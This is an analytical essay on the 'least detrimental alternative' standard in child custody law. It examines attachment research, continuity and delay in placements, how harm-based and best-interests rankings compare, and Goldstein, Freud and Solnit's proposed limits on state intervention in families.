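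All these figures describe the quality of a child's attachment, not the effect of breaking it, so they test the claim about lasting damage only indirectly. The families also differ from many in child protection cases. The 857 participants came from a low-risk sample, and in the typical sample in the pooled research that Groh and colleagues review, only about 17 percent of members were poor. A traumatic removal could have longer-lasting effects than these studies would detect. Still, they don't support the idea that early experience settles a child's character.

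Opie and colleagues stress that the findings apply to groups, with many individual exceptions, and cannot predict with certainty how a particular child will develop. The 1973 book's warnings about shallow attachments and a damaged conscience may prove true for some children, but a court would be wrong to treat them as predictions about the child before it.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

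Waters and Noyes agreed with Goldstein, Freud and Solnit that courts should not break up relationships casually, that families need as much certainty as possible, and that the child's own view of who provides support matters more than biology. But they thought the psychoanalytic explanation for these recommendations could mislead courts.

If separation is the main danger, an agency has little reason to keep helping the original parents once their child has settled elsewhere, because returning would mean another separation. Fear of long placements may also lead an agency to send a child home before the parents have a stable income or a safe place to live. Waters and Noyes thought that the threat of ending parents' rights because of a caseworker's delay was out of proportion to the likely harm. They were especially worried about case law, because once courts have adopted a guideline, people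 grow more confident in it without new evidence and forget the reasons for it, which they need in order to recognize exceptions.

Forslund and colleagues reached a similar position almost four decades later. They list the importance of one "psychological parent" among the misunderstandings that courts should give up, but one of their three principles is the continuity of "good-enough" care, or care that meets a child's basic needs without being ideal. A child's expectation that a particular adult will help does not simply transfer to a new adult, so a court that moves a child to a somewhat better home may do more harm than good. Forslund and colleagues compare this reasoning to the least detrimental alternative. Their case for continuity does not assume that love is in fixed supply or that a child has only one attachment.

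They describe a Swedish case that shows what can happen when a court or agency overlooks continuity. Twins had lived for a year in what was meant to be their permanent foster home, and seemed to be developing well. The authorities removed them solely because the foster parents, who had done well on every other assessment, had scored as "insecure" in an interview about attachment. The interview's designers had said that it was not adequately validated for judging whether someone could care for a child.

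In his 1984 interview, Goldstein responded to people who believed that children were better off with their biological parents in the long run, whatever the short-term disruption. He said that most people cannot make long-term predictions about children, so the state should rely on what it knows and on what short-term predictions can justify. For many children who have lived with one foster family for a long time, the short-term prediction is that a move would be enormously disruptive. This reasoning was also his answer to critics who said that the research did not prove his case. In effect, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to end the child's tie to that family.

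The argument is good, and most criticism of the theory doesn't undermine it. It assumes only that a move will probably hurt the child now and that the promised benefit is uncertain. Rutter's findings don't contradict either assumption. Strong evidence that the child is in serious danger where she is, for instance, can meet the burden of justifying a move.

If long-term predictions are too unreliable for courts to use, as Goldstein argues, then he cannot rely on the claim that separation causes lifelong damage, which is also a long-term prediction. Ending contact with a birth family can also break an attachment. If at least a third of the children in Poulin's study were attached to both their foster and birth families, then anyone who proposes to leave such a child with the foster family and end contact with the birth family should have to justify breaking that tie.

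## How is the least detrimental alternative chosen?

The burden of proof is on whoever wants to break a child's tie, but a judge still has to choose a home by a set date. In a sentence of the 1973 book that Batt quotes, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit define the least detrimental alternative as the placement, and the procedure for reaching it, that gives the child the greatest chance of being wanted and of keeping an unbroken relationship with at least one adult who is or will become the psychological parent. The choice must fit the child's sense of time and rest on short-term predictions, because nobody knows enough to make longer ones.

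### The definition phrase by phrase

The definition starts with "that specific placement and procedure for placement". The word "specific" limits the court to homes that exist, so it can compare a foster family with an aunt, but it can't compare either with the family the child deserved. Because the definition includes the procedure, a court that takes three years to place a girl with a family has done worse than one that places her with the same family in three weeks.

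Under Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's definition, the court chooses the placement that "maximizes" the child's "opportunity for being wanted" and for a continuous relationship with a psychological parent. Although the standard is named for doing the least harm, the definition does not mention harm again, so they in effect defined detriment as the loss of that opportunity. Whether this rule differs in logic from a search for the best placement remains open. The court can provide only an opportunity, because it can place a child with adults who want him but cannot make them go on wanting him.

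The 1973 definition does not mention income, schooling, religion or respectability. The Iowa Supreme Court gave weight to such things when it left Mark Painter with his grandparents. It praised their home for its "stable, dependable, conventional, middleclass, middlewest background" and described his father as a political liberal and reader of Zen Buddhism who was considering a move to Berkeley. All of this would have been irrelevant under the definition. Goldstein approved of the outcome, but his standard supports it only because Mark had formed a tie to his grandparents.

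The definition helps less when a child has a strong tie to one person but could form a longer-lasting one with someone else. Suppose a child is attached to a seriously ill grandmother, and a younger couple whom the child has never met wants to adopt. Relying on short-term predictions favours the grandmother. But her doctor may be able to predict fairly reliably that she has two years to live, and the definition doesn't specify how long the short term is.

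### Continuity, time and the limits of the law

The definition condenses three guidelines. One is that placement decisions should "safeguard the child's need for continuity of relationships", in the words of *The Psychological Parent-Child Relationship*. This follows from the account of the psychological parent. If a child develops through a tie to a particular adult, breaking that tie puts the child's development at risk. In his 1984 interview, Goldstein ranked the child's relationship with an adult, which he said had nothing to do with money, above the child's surroundings. He also wanted to preserve a child's way of life. He said a child who had grown up in a commune and had to leave should go somewhere similar, unless the commune was the reason for the removal.

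This guideline also protects adults. If nobody may interrupt the child's relationship with the psychological parent, that parent can raise the child without state interference or what the 1973 book called "law-aided and law-abetted harassment by disappointed adult claimants".

Another guideline is that decisions should follow the child's sense of time. Adults measure a delay by the calendar, but children, according to Goldstein, Freud and Solnit, experience it through "subjective feelings of impatience and frustration". Six months is a quarter of a two-year-old's life and about one-eightieth of a forty-year-old judge's, which illustrates why a timetable that suits lawyers may not suit a toddler. The 1973 claim, however, concerns how long a child can bear "loss and uncertainty", which cannot be calculated from the child's age.

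Under this standard, courts should treat a disputed placement as an emergency and give it priority over other business. In a divorce, they should decide custody in a separate proceeding, without waiting to settle maintenance or divide the property. Appeals should move much faster than usual. Batt, who criticises the theory at length, thinks even its most vigorous critics would agree that these cases should have priority.

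The Painter case shows how a slow procedure can affect the result. The trial judge awarded Mark to his father in 1965. The Iowa Supreme Court suspended that order during the appeal, so Mark stayed with his grandparents from July 1965 until the court ruled in their favour in 1966. The court relied on his tie to them, which presumably grew stronger during the appeal.

A hurried court may misjudge the adults, but deciding faster need not add much risk of error. A psychologist could fit the hours of observation that Waters and Noyes thought necessary into a couple of weeks. Most of a two-year delay is presumably taken up by queueing and adjournments, from which no one learns anything about the child.

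The remaining guideline concerns what the law cannot do. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit thought that a court could do little with a relationship except recognise it or break it up. Solnit quotes their remark that the bond between parent and child lies beyond judges' "constructive (though not beyond their destructive) reach". A judge can order a mother to let her son see his father on Saturdays, but can't make the visits affectionate. They also didn't think anyone could foresee a child's needs well enough to justify conditions about schooling, health care, religion or visits that would still make sense years later.

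They accepted that courts could make a few predictions. Besides identifying the psychological parent, a court could judge whether another adult had the capacity to become one. It could also expect a separation to do more damage if the child was young and the separation was long or of uncertain length. But they wrote that nobody could predict in detail how events in the family would affect the child's adult character.

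### From guidelines to a decision

Solnit presented the standard as the logical result of these guidelines. A judge applying it would first list the available placements, including the child's present home. Within a year of the book's publication, Aikman (1974), in *Child's Right to a Child-Centered Disposition*, urged juvenile courts to adopt the standard for neglect cases. He considered it more realistic about what a court can accomplish. He would have left children at home unless the home was very seriously deficient.

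Courts often have few alternatives to choose from. Derdeyn, Rogoff and Williams (1978), in *Alternatives to Absolute Termination of Parental Rights After Long-Term Foster Care*, found that after years in care a child could usually go back to the parents, be freed for adoption or remain in foster care. Judges who were unwilling either to end the parents' rights or to send the child home tended to settle for more foster care. Derdeyn and his colleagues wrote the article in response to a case in which they thought none of the usual options met the children's emotional needs.

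A judge can therefore apply the standard correctly and still reach a poor result, because the least harmful of three bad options may be quite harmful. Derdeyn and colleagues wanted to add another option, permanent placements that preserved some contact with the biological parents. In the New York study, about two thirds of the children still in care after five years had lost contact with their parents, so for many children this option would have come too late. The proposal also conflicts with the 1973 guidelines if the new parents object, since a court would then have to supervise the contact.

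Once the list is complete, the judge asks which adult is the psychological parent. This is easy in some cases, such as *Ellenwood*, a 1975 Oregon divorce. Both parents had lived rather unstable lives, but the daughters had always been in their mother's care. The appeal court left them with her and quoted heavily from *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*. Batt remarks that many decisions of this kind seem to consist almost entirely of paraphrase or quotation. If no adult has a tie to the child yet, the judge looks for one who wants the child and could form a tie soon.

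The judge then has to count the harm of waiting. Solnit complained that adults keep a child waiting for the ideal placement while the delay harms the child's development. For example, a two-year-old might be able to go to a suitable couple today, or in eight months to a couple who seem slightly better. A judge applying the best interests standard might well wait, but under the 1973 standard the second couple would need to be much better to make up for the eight months, which are a third of her life so far.

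The process can also harm a child who is never moved. Goldstein described a girl who had lived with the same foster family for five years. Her foster parents had considered adopting her but held back because one of them was ill. A new caseworker, who believed that every child in care should have a permanent home, visited the girl at school and promised to find her an adoptive family. The girl thought she was about to lose the two people she regarded as her real parents. A supervisor stopped the plan, and Goldstein used the episode to argue that permanence depends on who continues to care for the child, whatever the legal arrangement.

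The placement should also be final. The 1973 book included a model child placement law, and John Torrens's 1984 review of the revised edition listed its main recommendations. Adoption should be final from the day of placement, with no trial period. The adult with custody should have complete authority over the child's future. Long-term foster care should count as "common-law adoption", in which years of care create a family much as years of living together create a common-law marriage.

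Goldstein, Freud and Solnit reasoned that any condition attached to a placement gives someone grounds for going back to court. As long as that can happen, neither the child nor the adult can be sure the placement will last. Ordinary custody law lets a judge change an award when circumstances change, and Batt reports that many scholars, lawyers and judges were astounded by the idea of giving up this power. Even after a final placement, the state can step in if the new parents neglect or abuse the child, as it could with any family.

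However, if judges are bad at predicting how a placement will turn out, that seems to be a reason to review it later. A judge who reviews it after two years can observe how the child is doing and needs to predict much less. So poor foresight alone can't justify making the placement final. The case for finality depends on how much a child suffers from knowing, or sensing, that the placement could still change. Such distress is plausible for a nine-year-old who has already moved three times. It is less obvious for a baby whose new parents can keep the uncertainty to themselves, although their worry may make them hold back emotionally from the child.

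### The nine-year-old and the unknown father

In the 1984 interview, Goldstein discussed a child who had lived in foster care from the age of three weeks to nine years. The biological father, who had never identified himself before, then asked for his child.

The realistic placements are the foster home and the father's home. The foster parents are the psychological parents, since they have cared for the child for almost all of those nine years. The father is a stranger to the child. He might in time become a psychological parent, perhaps even a better one than they are, but the standard gives an existing tie priority over greater potential. Predicting the disruption of a move also means looking only a short way ahead, while predicting any benefit of growing up with a biological parent means looking much further. Under the standard, the child stays, the court makes the arrangement final as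 soon as it can, and the foster parents decide whether the child meets the father.

The choice does not depend on whether the father is to blame. He may never have known he had a child. Goldstein said that people "get stuck on" fault, when the court should look at what is happening to the child.

Goldstein's daughter Anne, then a law student, interviewed him and asked whether he would change his mind if research showed that never knowing one's biological parents did more harm than a long separation followed by a return. Goldstein accepted that this would overturn the guidelines. If experts could show that such children suffered more from staying with a foster parent who might deny them access to their father, or information about him, than from going to live with him, then the least detrimental alternative would be to send the nine-year-old to live with the father, even though he was a stranger.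 Goldstein said he would be sceptical of such a finding because it would contradict ordinary experience, but that he "could be convinced".

He also asked what the researchers meant by "know". If children are harmed by having no information about their father, the foster parents can tell the child who he is. If the harm comes from never meeting him, they can arrange visits. Only evidence that a child needs to live with the father would support a move, and it would have to come from studies of children who already had long-standing ties elsewhere. Findings about newborns, or about adults who wish they had known their fathers, would not be enough.

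Even then, Goldstein did not want the state to adopt a rule that every such child should move. A finding might hold for some children but not others, and he thought that statistics "have the burden of overcoming common sense and ordinary knowledge". This is a reasonable defence against hasty reforms, but common sense is less neutral than he implied, since the judges who preferred blood relatives also thought they were following ordinary knowledge about who would love a child.

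Different facts could change the answer without any new research. If the father had visited every week for nine years, the child might have a tie to him as well. If the foster parents had grown tired of the child, staying would no longer give the child a chance to be wanted. If the father had appeared when the child was five weeks old, the foster parents' two weeks of care would hardly have created a bond worth protecting against him.

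Courts of the period disagreed on cases like this. Derdeyn and colleagues describe a 1973 Pennsylvania decision about another child, who had lived in one foster home from the age of three weeks to nine years. The agency had removed the child because a relatively inexperienced worker disliked the atmosphere of the home. The appeal court sided with the foster parents because it thought the separation would be devastating. In California in 1969, an agency took an eight-year-old boy from the foster parents who had raised him from the age of three days and placed him with prospective adopters. The foster parents had applied to adopt him themselves but could not get a hearing.

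### Why a wrongful removal should stand

The state had taken nothing from the unknown father. Leaving a child with the current caregivers is harder to defend when the state should never have removed the child. Even so, Goldstein would also leave a child wrongly taken from poor parents with the current caregivers, and compensate the parents with money.

He argued that either the parents or the child must suffer for the mistake. The child has already lost one home because of it, and a return would take away another. He said a court does not put right an earlier wrong by "inflicting yet another wrong on the child".

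When Anne Goldstein mentioned the Dutch decision after the Second World War to return Jewish children to their original families, he agreed that a society could decide that something else, such as the rights of poor women or of minorities, mattered more than a particular child's well-being. But he said the society should then admit that it was using the child as compensation, and should not describe the return as being in the child's interests.

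This argument is strongest when the mistake is old. If a court discovers after three weeks that an agency had no grounds to remove a four-year-old, she is still attached to her parents, and continuity is a reason to send her home at once. Even after several years, the argument assumes that the child's attachment to her new caregivers has largely replaced her attachment to her parents, but Poulin's study suggests that many foster children keep both.

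In the symposium issue that carried Goldstein's interview, the lawyer Martin Guggenheim wrote that some child care workers deliberately prolonged placements because they had a low opinion of the biological parents. The theory gave agencies an unintended incentive to do so, since a longer separation strengthened the case against returning the child. Goldstein replied that this contradicted everything he and his co-authors proposed. They wanted agencies to make every effort to keep families together, and foster parents to keep the child's ties to the original family alive. He compared their ideas to a paring knife, which is worth inventing even though someone may use it to stab a person.

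That reply defends his intentions, but Guggenheim's point was about incentives. If the outcome depends on how much time has passed, whoever controls the timing has an advantage, and in foster care this is usually the agency. A right to damages would counter that incentive only if parents too poor to keep their child could find a lawyer and win, perhaps years later. Leaving the child in place may be right for that child and still encourage agencies to create more cases like it. The theory's best protection against this is probably its demand for speed, if courts apply it to removals as strictly as to adoptions. A court that reviews a removal within days can correct a mistake before the child becomes attached to a foster family.

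### Steinhauer's casework guide

The psychiatrist Paul Steinhauer's *The Least Detrimental Alternative* is a guide for people who plan the care of foster children, based on attachment theory according to Miljkovitch's (1991) review. Much of it concerns the choice that Derdeyn and colleagues had found so limited. Steinhauer thought that professionals sometimes naively assumed that adoption was always more permanent and better than foster care. He proposed "planned permanent foster care", in which a child stays permanently with one foster family without being adopted. This arrangement would have suited the girl whose caseworker went looking for adopters well.

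Steinhauer's views on contact and supervision differed from those in the 1973 book. He considered "multiple attachments" an advantage for foster children and wanted them to stay in touch with their biological families. He also gave guidelines for preventing foster placement breakdowns and compared four models of foster care for more disturbed children. The models combined therapeutic fostering with groups where foster parents received supervision and supported one another.

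Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted the authorities to choose a family and then withdraw. Steinhauer expected many placements to fail if the authorities withdrew. His approach suits children whom few families could manage without help, but it requires an agency with the staff and money to keep providing it. He also favoured paying foster parents a salary, and argued that agencies that saved money by not doing so would lose more in the long run.

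## Is doing the least harm different from doing the most good?

A judge who ranks the available homes from least to most harmful will often get the same order as one who ranks them from best to worst. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit offered their standard as a correction to the best interests standard, but the new wording changes a decision only if the judge also compares different placements, looks less far ahead or counts harm in a particular way.

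### Two names for one ranking

In 1975, the law professor Robert Mnookin described what a fully rational judge would have to do to find the best placement, and he defended the analysis again in *Child Custody Revisited* (2014). The judge would list the possible outcomes of each placement, estimate the probability of each outcome, and give each one a value for the child. The best placement is the one whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability.

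Suppose a girl lives with foster parents, and a court can leave her there or move her to an aunt. Suppose also that one number could express how well her life will go. Staying gives her 60, while moving gives her equal chances of 90 and 40. Moving averages 65, so a judge looking for the best placement would send her to the aunt.

Now suppose the judge looks for the least harmful placement and measures harm as the distance below 100. Staying does 40 points of harm. Moving does either 10 or 60, which averages 35, so the girl goes to the aunt again.

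The two methods always agree if harm is a fixed baseline B minus welfare W. Average harm is then B minus average welfare, so the placement with the highest average welfare has the lowest average harm. This is true whether the baseline is 100 or 1,000. Even a baseline of 60, the girl's present welfare, gives the same answer if the judge lets possible gains offset possible losses.

### What changes the choice

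Other ways of counting harm do change the result. The table applies several of them to the same girl.

| What the judge compares | Staying | Moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 60 | 65 | Move |
| Average harm from a baseline of 100 | 40 | 35 | Move |
| Welfare in the worst case | 60 | 40 | Stay |
| Average loss from her present state, ignoring gains | 0 | 10 | Stay |
| Largest possible regret | 30 | 20 | Move |
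| Average welfare if moving involves a delay that costs 10 | 60 | 55 | Stay |

A judge who guards against the worst case looks only at the lowest number for each placement. Such a judge ignores probabilities, and so would keep the girl with her foster parents even if the move had a 99 percent chance of going well.

A judge who counts losses but not missed gains reaches the same decision for a different reason. This judge counts the 20 the girl loses if the move goes badly but ignores the 30 she gains if it goes well. Under this rule, staying at 60 is as good as a guaranteed rise to 90, since neither involves a loss. A milder rule would count gains but give losses more weight. In this example, the two placements tie when losses count one and a half times as much as gains.

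Regret is the gap between what the girl gets and what the other choice would have given her. She might miss out on 30 points by staying or 20 by moving, so minimising the maximum regret favours moving. Guarding against the worst outcome and guarding against the largest regret are both cautious policies, but they lead to opposite decisions here.

Dropping ideal options makes no difference to a judge who compares averages, because nobody could have chosen a home that doesn't exist, but it can matter to a judge who compares regrets. Suppose the second judge also imagines a perfect family that would give the girl 100. Staying would then involve a regret of 40, and moving could involve a regret of 60, so staying looks better. Once the judge stops considering the perfect family, moving looks better again.

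Delay has a simpler effect. If the aunt cannot take the girl for some months, and waiting leaves the girl 10 points worse off however the move turns out, moving gives 80 or 30. Any loss above 5 points reverses the comparison of averages. A loss of 10 also reverses the comparison of regrets, and staying is then the better choice under every rule in the table.

The judge may also refuse to use distant forecasts. Suppose the girl would miss her foster parents so badly that her first year with the aunt would be worth 45, even if the move later succeeded. A judge who looks only at that year compares 45 with 60 and leaves her where she is. Ignoring the later years goes further than admitting uncertainty about them, which is already included in the equal chances of 90 and 40.

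A competent judge applying the best interests standard should already count the harm of delay and consider only homes that are available. A judge who knows nothing about the distant future should not let it affect a best interests decision either. The limit to short-term predictions matters when the judge has some evidence about later years, even if weak, and the rule forbids using it. Rules that consider only the worst case or only losses differ more deeply from the best interests standard, because they can reject the placement with the better average outcome even when the judge's forecasts are sound.

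### Harm compared with what?

Philosophers often define harm by comparison. On one account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On another, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On a third, which involves no comparison, being in a sufficiently bad condition is itself a harm.

The definition of harm matters for a child whom the state wrongly removed years ago. Going back to her parents may be a loss compared with her life today, but both going back and staying may be losses compared with the life she would have had if the agency had never removed her. If harm is defined without a comparison, a foster home where she does very badly harms her even if nobody moves her.

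The choice of baseline can decide a case if the judge counts only losses. In the invented case, staying does less harm from any baseline between 40 and 80, and moving does less harm from any baseline above 80. Two judges who agree about every fact can therefore disagree about which placement is less harmful. One who uses the girl's present state, at 60, as the baseline would leave her with the foster parents, while one who uses a thriving child's, at 90, would send her to the aunt.

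Goldstein used one comparison to judge the removal and another to choose the placement. He accepted that a wrongful removal wronged the child as well as the parents, which only makes sense if one compares her life with what it would have been without the removal. But he chose her placement by looking at what would happen to her next. The two are consistent because a court can choose only among possible futures. His decision to leave her with the new family requires only the prediction that she would be worse off going back than staying, not a special baseline.

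### Which reading fits the text?

The phrase "least detrimental" implies that every available placement is detrimental to some degree. The obvious comparison is with the intact family that the child has lost, which fits Goldstein's remark that nothing is best once that family breaks up. If the intact family is better than every option, the least detrimental placement is the best one available. Solnit came close to saying this when he wrote that after such a breakup the child's best interests are "more realistically expressed" as the least detrimental alternative. The 1973 definition also directs the court to maximise an opportunity, which sounds more like looking for the best placement than avoiding the worst.

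The text clearly supports counting delay and relying on short-term predictions, because the definition includes both. It only partly supports counting losses alone. Goldstein put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to break a child's existing ties, and the 1973 book ranked an adult with such a tie above one with more potential as a parent. But Goldstein accepted that good evidence could meet that burden, so he discounted uncertain gains rather than ignoring them.

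There is also some support for guarding against the worst case. Goldstein wanted to avoid "a massive error", which he thought possible because the state was "such a gross instrument". But he was objecting to a general policy of preferring biological parents, and a bad policy repeats the same mistake for thousands of children. He could have feared this without believing that judges should decide each case by the worst possible outcome for the child. The regret reading fits least well, since it gives a missed improvement the same weight as an equal loss.

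### Why change the words?

The two phrases may affect real judges differently, even if an ideal judge would rank the options the same way under both. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted courts to be more modest about what they knew. Mnookin supported them on this point in 2014, when he wrote that mental health professionals still could not accurately predict how different custody arrangements would affect children in the long run, and that the lists of factors in state laws did little to guide judges. He suspected that such an open standard encouraged judges to rely on intuition. One Iowa court admitted that trial judges often come away from a custody dispute with a "gut feeling" that one parent is a better fit.

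Modesty could also lead courts to settle custody disputes by tossing a coin, as Karl O. Moene suggested in an Oslo seminar on child custody laws. The political scientist Jon Elster's lectures on lotteries, *Taming Chance* (1987), grew partly out of that seminar. Elster argues that people are reluctant to admit the limits of reason and prefer "the rituals of reason". He thinks that when there are no reasons for choosing one option over another, one might as well choose at random.

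The 1973 book comes close to recommending a coin toss when it calls for a quick, final award to either of two equally suitable psychological parents. But if only one adult has a tie to the child, the court has a reason to choose that adult, because it can predict the immediate pain of a separation. Unlike a coin toss, Goldstein's standard therefore uses the little that he thought courts could know.

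The new wording may also discourage waiting for an ideal placement, which Solnit complained about, since someone trying to limit the damage has a reason to stop searching once a suitable family is available. This seems psychologically plausible, but only a study of judges could show whether the new phrase makes them decide faster.

Finally, talk of detriment draws attention to the harm that officials do. A judge comparing two homes can easily overlook how the hearings, visits and moves that the court orders also affect the child. According to Taub, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit believed that a child needs to see the parent as all-knowing and all-powerful, and that state intrusion which weakens the family is "invariably detrimental". In his interview, Goldstein was a little more cautious, saying that the least intrusive intervention is "usually" the least detrimental alternative. His version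 is easier to defend because it treats intrusion, like delay, as a harm that a large enough benefit to the child can outweigh.

### Is it only a new label?

Mnookin argued in 1975 that society had no clear consensus on the values a judge should use to determine what was "best" or "least detrimental" for a child. One judge may think a strict, orderly home is better for a boy than a relaxed, affectionate one, and another may think the opposite. Asking them which home is less harmful will not reduce their disagreement.

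Medical law has a similar dispute over whether courts should override parents' decisions only when those decisions threaten significant harm, or whenever they conflict with the child's best interests. *How should we decide how to treat the child* points out that the vagueness of best interests favors the harm test only if harm is less vague. Dominic Wilkinson, a prominent defender of the harm test, concedes that it may be vague too and rests his case on other arguments.

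*Harm is all you need?* adds that "harm" is a strongly evaluative word, which makes it awkward to use against well-meaning parents whom nobody wants to condemn. The same problem could arise in a custody case. An aunt who loses under the best interests standard learns that another home would suit the child better, but under the 1973 wording she learns that her home would do the child more harm. These articles are about when to overrule parents, not how to rank placements, but the word "harm" is no clearer in a ranking.

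People agree more readily about what is very bad than about what is best. Mnookin calls a case easy if one placement exposes the child to a substantial risk of serious harm in the short run and the other does not. The judge can then decide without a long-term forecast, but a judge looking for the best placement would also get these cases right. Mnookin adds that a case is easy only if exactly one claimant is well known to the child and does not endanger the child, and most custody disputes are not like that.

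Lawyers can adopt the new phrase without adopting the rest of the theory. *Achieving Safe, Permanent Homes for Colorado Children*, an article on legal practice, interprets the best interests standard as one that promotes the least detrimental alternative. It discusses a boy named Josh, whose interest in staying with his psychological parents has to be balanced against the preference for a biological grandparent. His guardian ad litem, who represents a child's interests in court, must consider both the short term and the long term. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would have excluded the long term, so the article uses their phrase without a rule that could have changed the decision. The charge of relabelling is fair against the phrase but less fair against the full 1973 definition, which includes rules for how judges should treat delay and distant forecasts.

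### Does it favour whoever has the child now?

Another objection is that a standard built on continuity rewards whoever already has the child. Besharov complained that the 1979 rules on longtime caretakers ignored how the care had begun. Parents who informally left a child with a friend, neighbour or relative for long enough could lose the child if the caretaker refused to give the child back. Besharov expected this to hurt minority and disadvantaged families most, because many of them depended on such arrangements. In the mid-1970s the New York Coalition for Families, a group of professionals in child welfare, social work and law, had already protested that the 1973 book was legitimising the break-up of poor Black and Hispanic families.

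Strauss and Strauss call King Solomon's judgment between two women who claimed the same baby "the easy case", partly because Solomon had the advantage of surprise. They explain that claimants who know the rule in advance can manipulate it. If the rule favours the current carer, an adult who expects a dispute has a reason to get hold of the child early and then play for time, like the child care workers whom Guggenheim criticised. A coin toss would remove that incentive, but if only one home offered the child an established relationship, the toss would break that relationship half the time.

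Either standard justifies some preference for the current carers, because the child benefits from the tie to them. In the invented case, the girl's 60 for staying already includes what she gets from her foster parents, and the figures for moving already include the pain of leaving them. A judge who also ignores what she might gain from the aunt is favouring the foster parents twice.

The extra protection could still make sense if officials tend to overrate the homes they want to move children to. If a successful move would give the girl 75 rather than 90, the average for moving falls to 57.5, and she should stay. But this is a reason to correct the forecast by roughly the amount that officials exaggerate, not to disregard all gains.

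A judge who leaves children where they are is also predicting how they will fare there. In *Alsager*, a case that Besharov cites, everyone involved, including the parents, assumed that the children should not go home. By the time the case returned to the lower court, conditions in their foster placements had deteriorated so much that going back to their parents seemed the most appropriate choice. A judge who had treated the existing placements as the safe option would have left the children in them.

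## When may the state step in at all?

The least detrimental alternative standard applies only after a child's case reaches court, and by the late 1970s American officials had wide powers to bring cases there. According to Wald, state agencies received abuse reports about more than half a million families in 1978, and courts and agencies removed over 30,000 children a year from their homes. Typical laws let officials act if a home was "unfit" or a child lacked "proper care", and no state had well-developed guidelines on when to use compulsion.

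Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wrote *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979) to limit the state's power to intervene. Wald, who had himself drafted restrictive standards for the American Bar Association, called the book's grounds for intervention the most restrictive anyone had proposed.

### Three questions in order

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit first asked what gives officials probable cause to inquire into a family, and what those officials must find before they may ask a court to change or end a parent's role. They then asked what gives the court sufficient cause to grant that request. The court considers which placement is least detrimental, the subject of the 1973 book, only if it has sufficient cause.

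If a neighbour reported that a boy lived in a filthy flat, a caseworker guided by the best interests standard might visit and consider whether he would do better elsewhere. Under the 1979 scheme, she could not investigate, because a dirty home is not a ground for intervention, so nobody would compare the flat with a foster home.

Taub quotes the book's statement that a child's interests are "merged" with those of the other family members as long as the family is viable. Once a court finds that the family has failed, the child's interests come before those of every adult. This sequence reconciles the two books. The first gives little weight to adults' rights because it deals with cases where the state has already intervened, while the second protects parents from officials who have not yet shown a reason to intervene. The sequence also means that a court cannot consider a badly off child's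 interests separately if the case meets no ground for intervention.

Under the proposed procedures, officials could investigate only if they reasonably believed that a ground for intervention applied, and then in the least intrusive way possible. They could remove a child before a hearing only in an emergency that threatened serious bodily injury. Every state then required reporting of suspected abuse. Wald understood Goldstein, Freud and Solnit to oppose this requirement, partly because it might discourage parents from getting medical care for their children.

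In 1973 the three authors wanted children to have their own lawyers whenever custody was at issue. They now thought a child should normally get one only after the court had found a ground for intervening, because they saw decisions about legal help as part of a parent's authority. They made exceptions for contested divorces, emergency removals and parents who asked for a separate lawyer. Solnit quotes Anna Freud, who thought it a "privilege of childhood" to deal with the law only through one's parents.

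### The grounds

Wald and Besharov both list the grounds for state intervention. The last two in the table appear only in the model code at the back of the book.

| Ground | Condition |
|---|---|
| Custody dispute | Separating parents cannot agree and ask a court to decide |
| Relinquishment | A parent asks to give up the child |
| Claim by longtime caretakers | The caretakers ask to become the child's parents, or refuse to hand the child over to the parents or an agency |
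| Absent parents | Both parents, or the only or custodial parent, have died or disappeared without arranging for the child's care |
| Sexual offence | A criminal court has convicted a parent of a sexual offence against the child, or acquitted the parent by reason of insanity |
| Serious bodily injury | A parent has inflicted such an injury, tried to inflict it, or repeatedly failed to prevent it |
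| Refusal of medical care | Medical experts agree that the treatment is appropriate and not experimental; the child would die without it; and it offers a chance of normal healthy growth or "a life worth living" |
| Breach of general laws | Parents refuse to obey immunisation, education or labour laws that apply to all children |
| Offence by the child | The child has committed a crime |

A custody dispute or a relinquishment does not imply that a parent has done anything wrong. Divorcing parents who agree about their children would not need a judge's approval. A claim by longtime caretakers depends on how long they have cared for the child, regardless of how the arrangement began.

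The ground for absent parents includes parents in prison or hospital, but only if they have made no arrangements for their child's care. If a mother goes to prison and leaves her son with her sister, officials may check that the sister has him and must then leave them alone.

In cases of sexual abuse, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would make the child protection court wait for the criminal court. They thought such abuse always harmed the child, but they feared that an inquiry could do still more damage, and they saw no agreement on treatment. They therefore wanted the high standard of proof that criminal courts require. This ground for intervention covers only parents. A mother's boyfriend could go to prison for abusing her child, but his crime would not in itself allow the child protection court to act.

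Parents would make every medical decision that was not a matter of life and death, including whether a child should have an operation to prevent blindness. Goldstein's earlier article, *Medical care for the child at risk* (1977), also defended parents' authority over treatment, starting from the legal presumption that parents are able to decide what is good for their children. In 1979 he and his co-authors added that if a court overruled parents who wanted to let a severely disabled newborn die, the state would have to pay for the child's care and find adults who wanted the child, not just an institution.

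### What the grounds leave out

Most of what American law then called abuse or neglect is not on this list. A beating that leaves bruises would count only if the parent was trying to cause a worse injury. Poor food, thin clothing or a lack of supervision would count only if the child repeatedly suffered serious injuries as a result.

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would never let the state intervene for emotional harm alone. They accepted that emotional disorders seriously threaten a child's development, but objected that "emotional neglect" was too vague to give parents fair warning, that nobody could be sure a parent had caused a child's problems, and that experts disagreed about treatment. They also thought therapy for a young child was unlikely to work if the parents were forced to cooperate.

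Families could still accept help voluntarily, and Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted such services to be widely available. But the parents who most endanger their children may be the least willing to accept help. Besharov lists children tied to bedposts for days, locked in closets or forced to eat soap. Under the three authors' proposal, the state could not protect these children unless they also suffered serious bodily injury. He suspects that Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would want the state to act in such cases.

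### Four arguments for a high bar

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit argued on psychological grounds that any state intrusion shakes a child's belief in all-powerful parents too early, and that even a temporary intrusion can leave children anxious, less trusting and harder to control. The argument applies to a caseworker's weekly visits as well as to removal. It is the only one of their four arguments that implies even competent, gentle supervision would be bad for the child.

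Their complaint that the state is too crude to do a parent's work also supports a high threshold for intervention, because a child removed from a bad home may be placed with adults who want her no more than her parents did. This argument is strong where services are stretched and each caseworker supervises dozens of children, but weaker where a family can get a trained helper at home every day.

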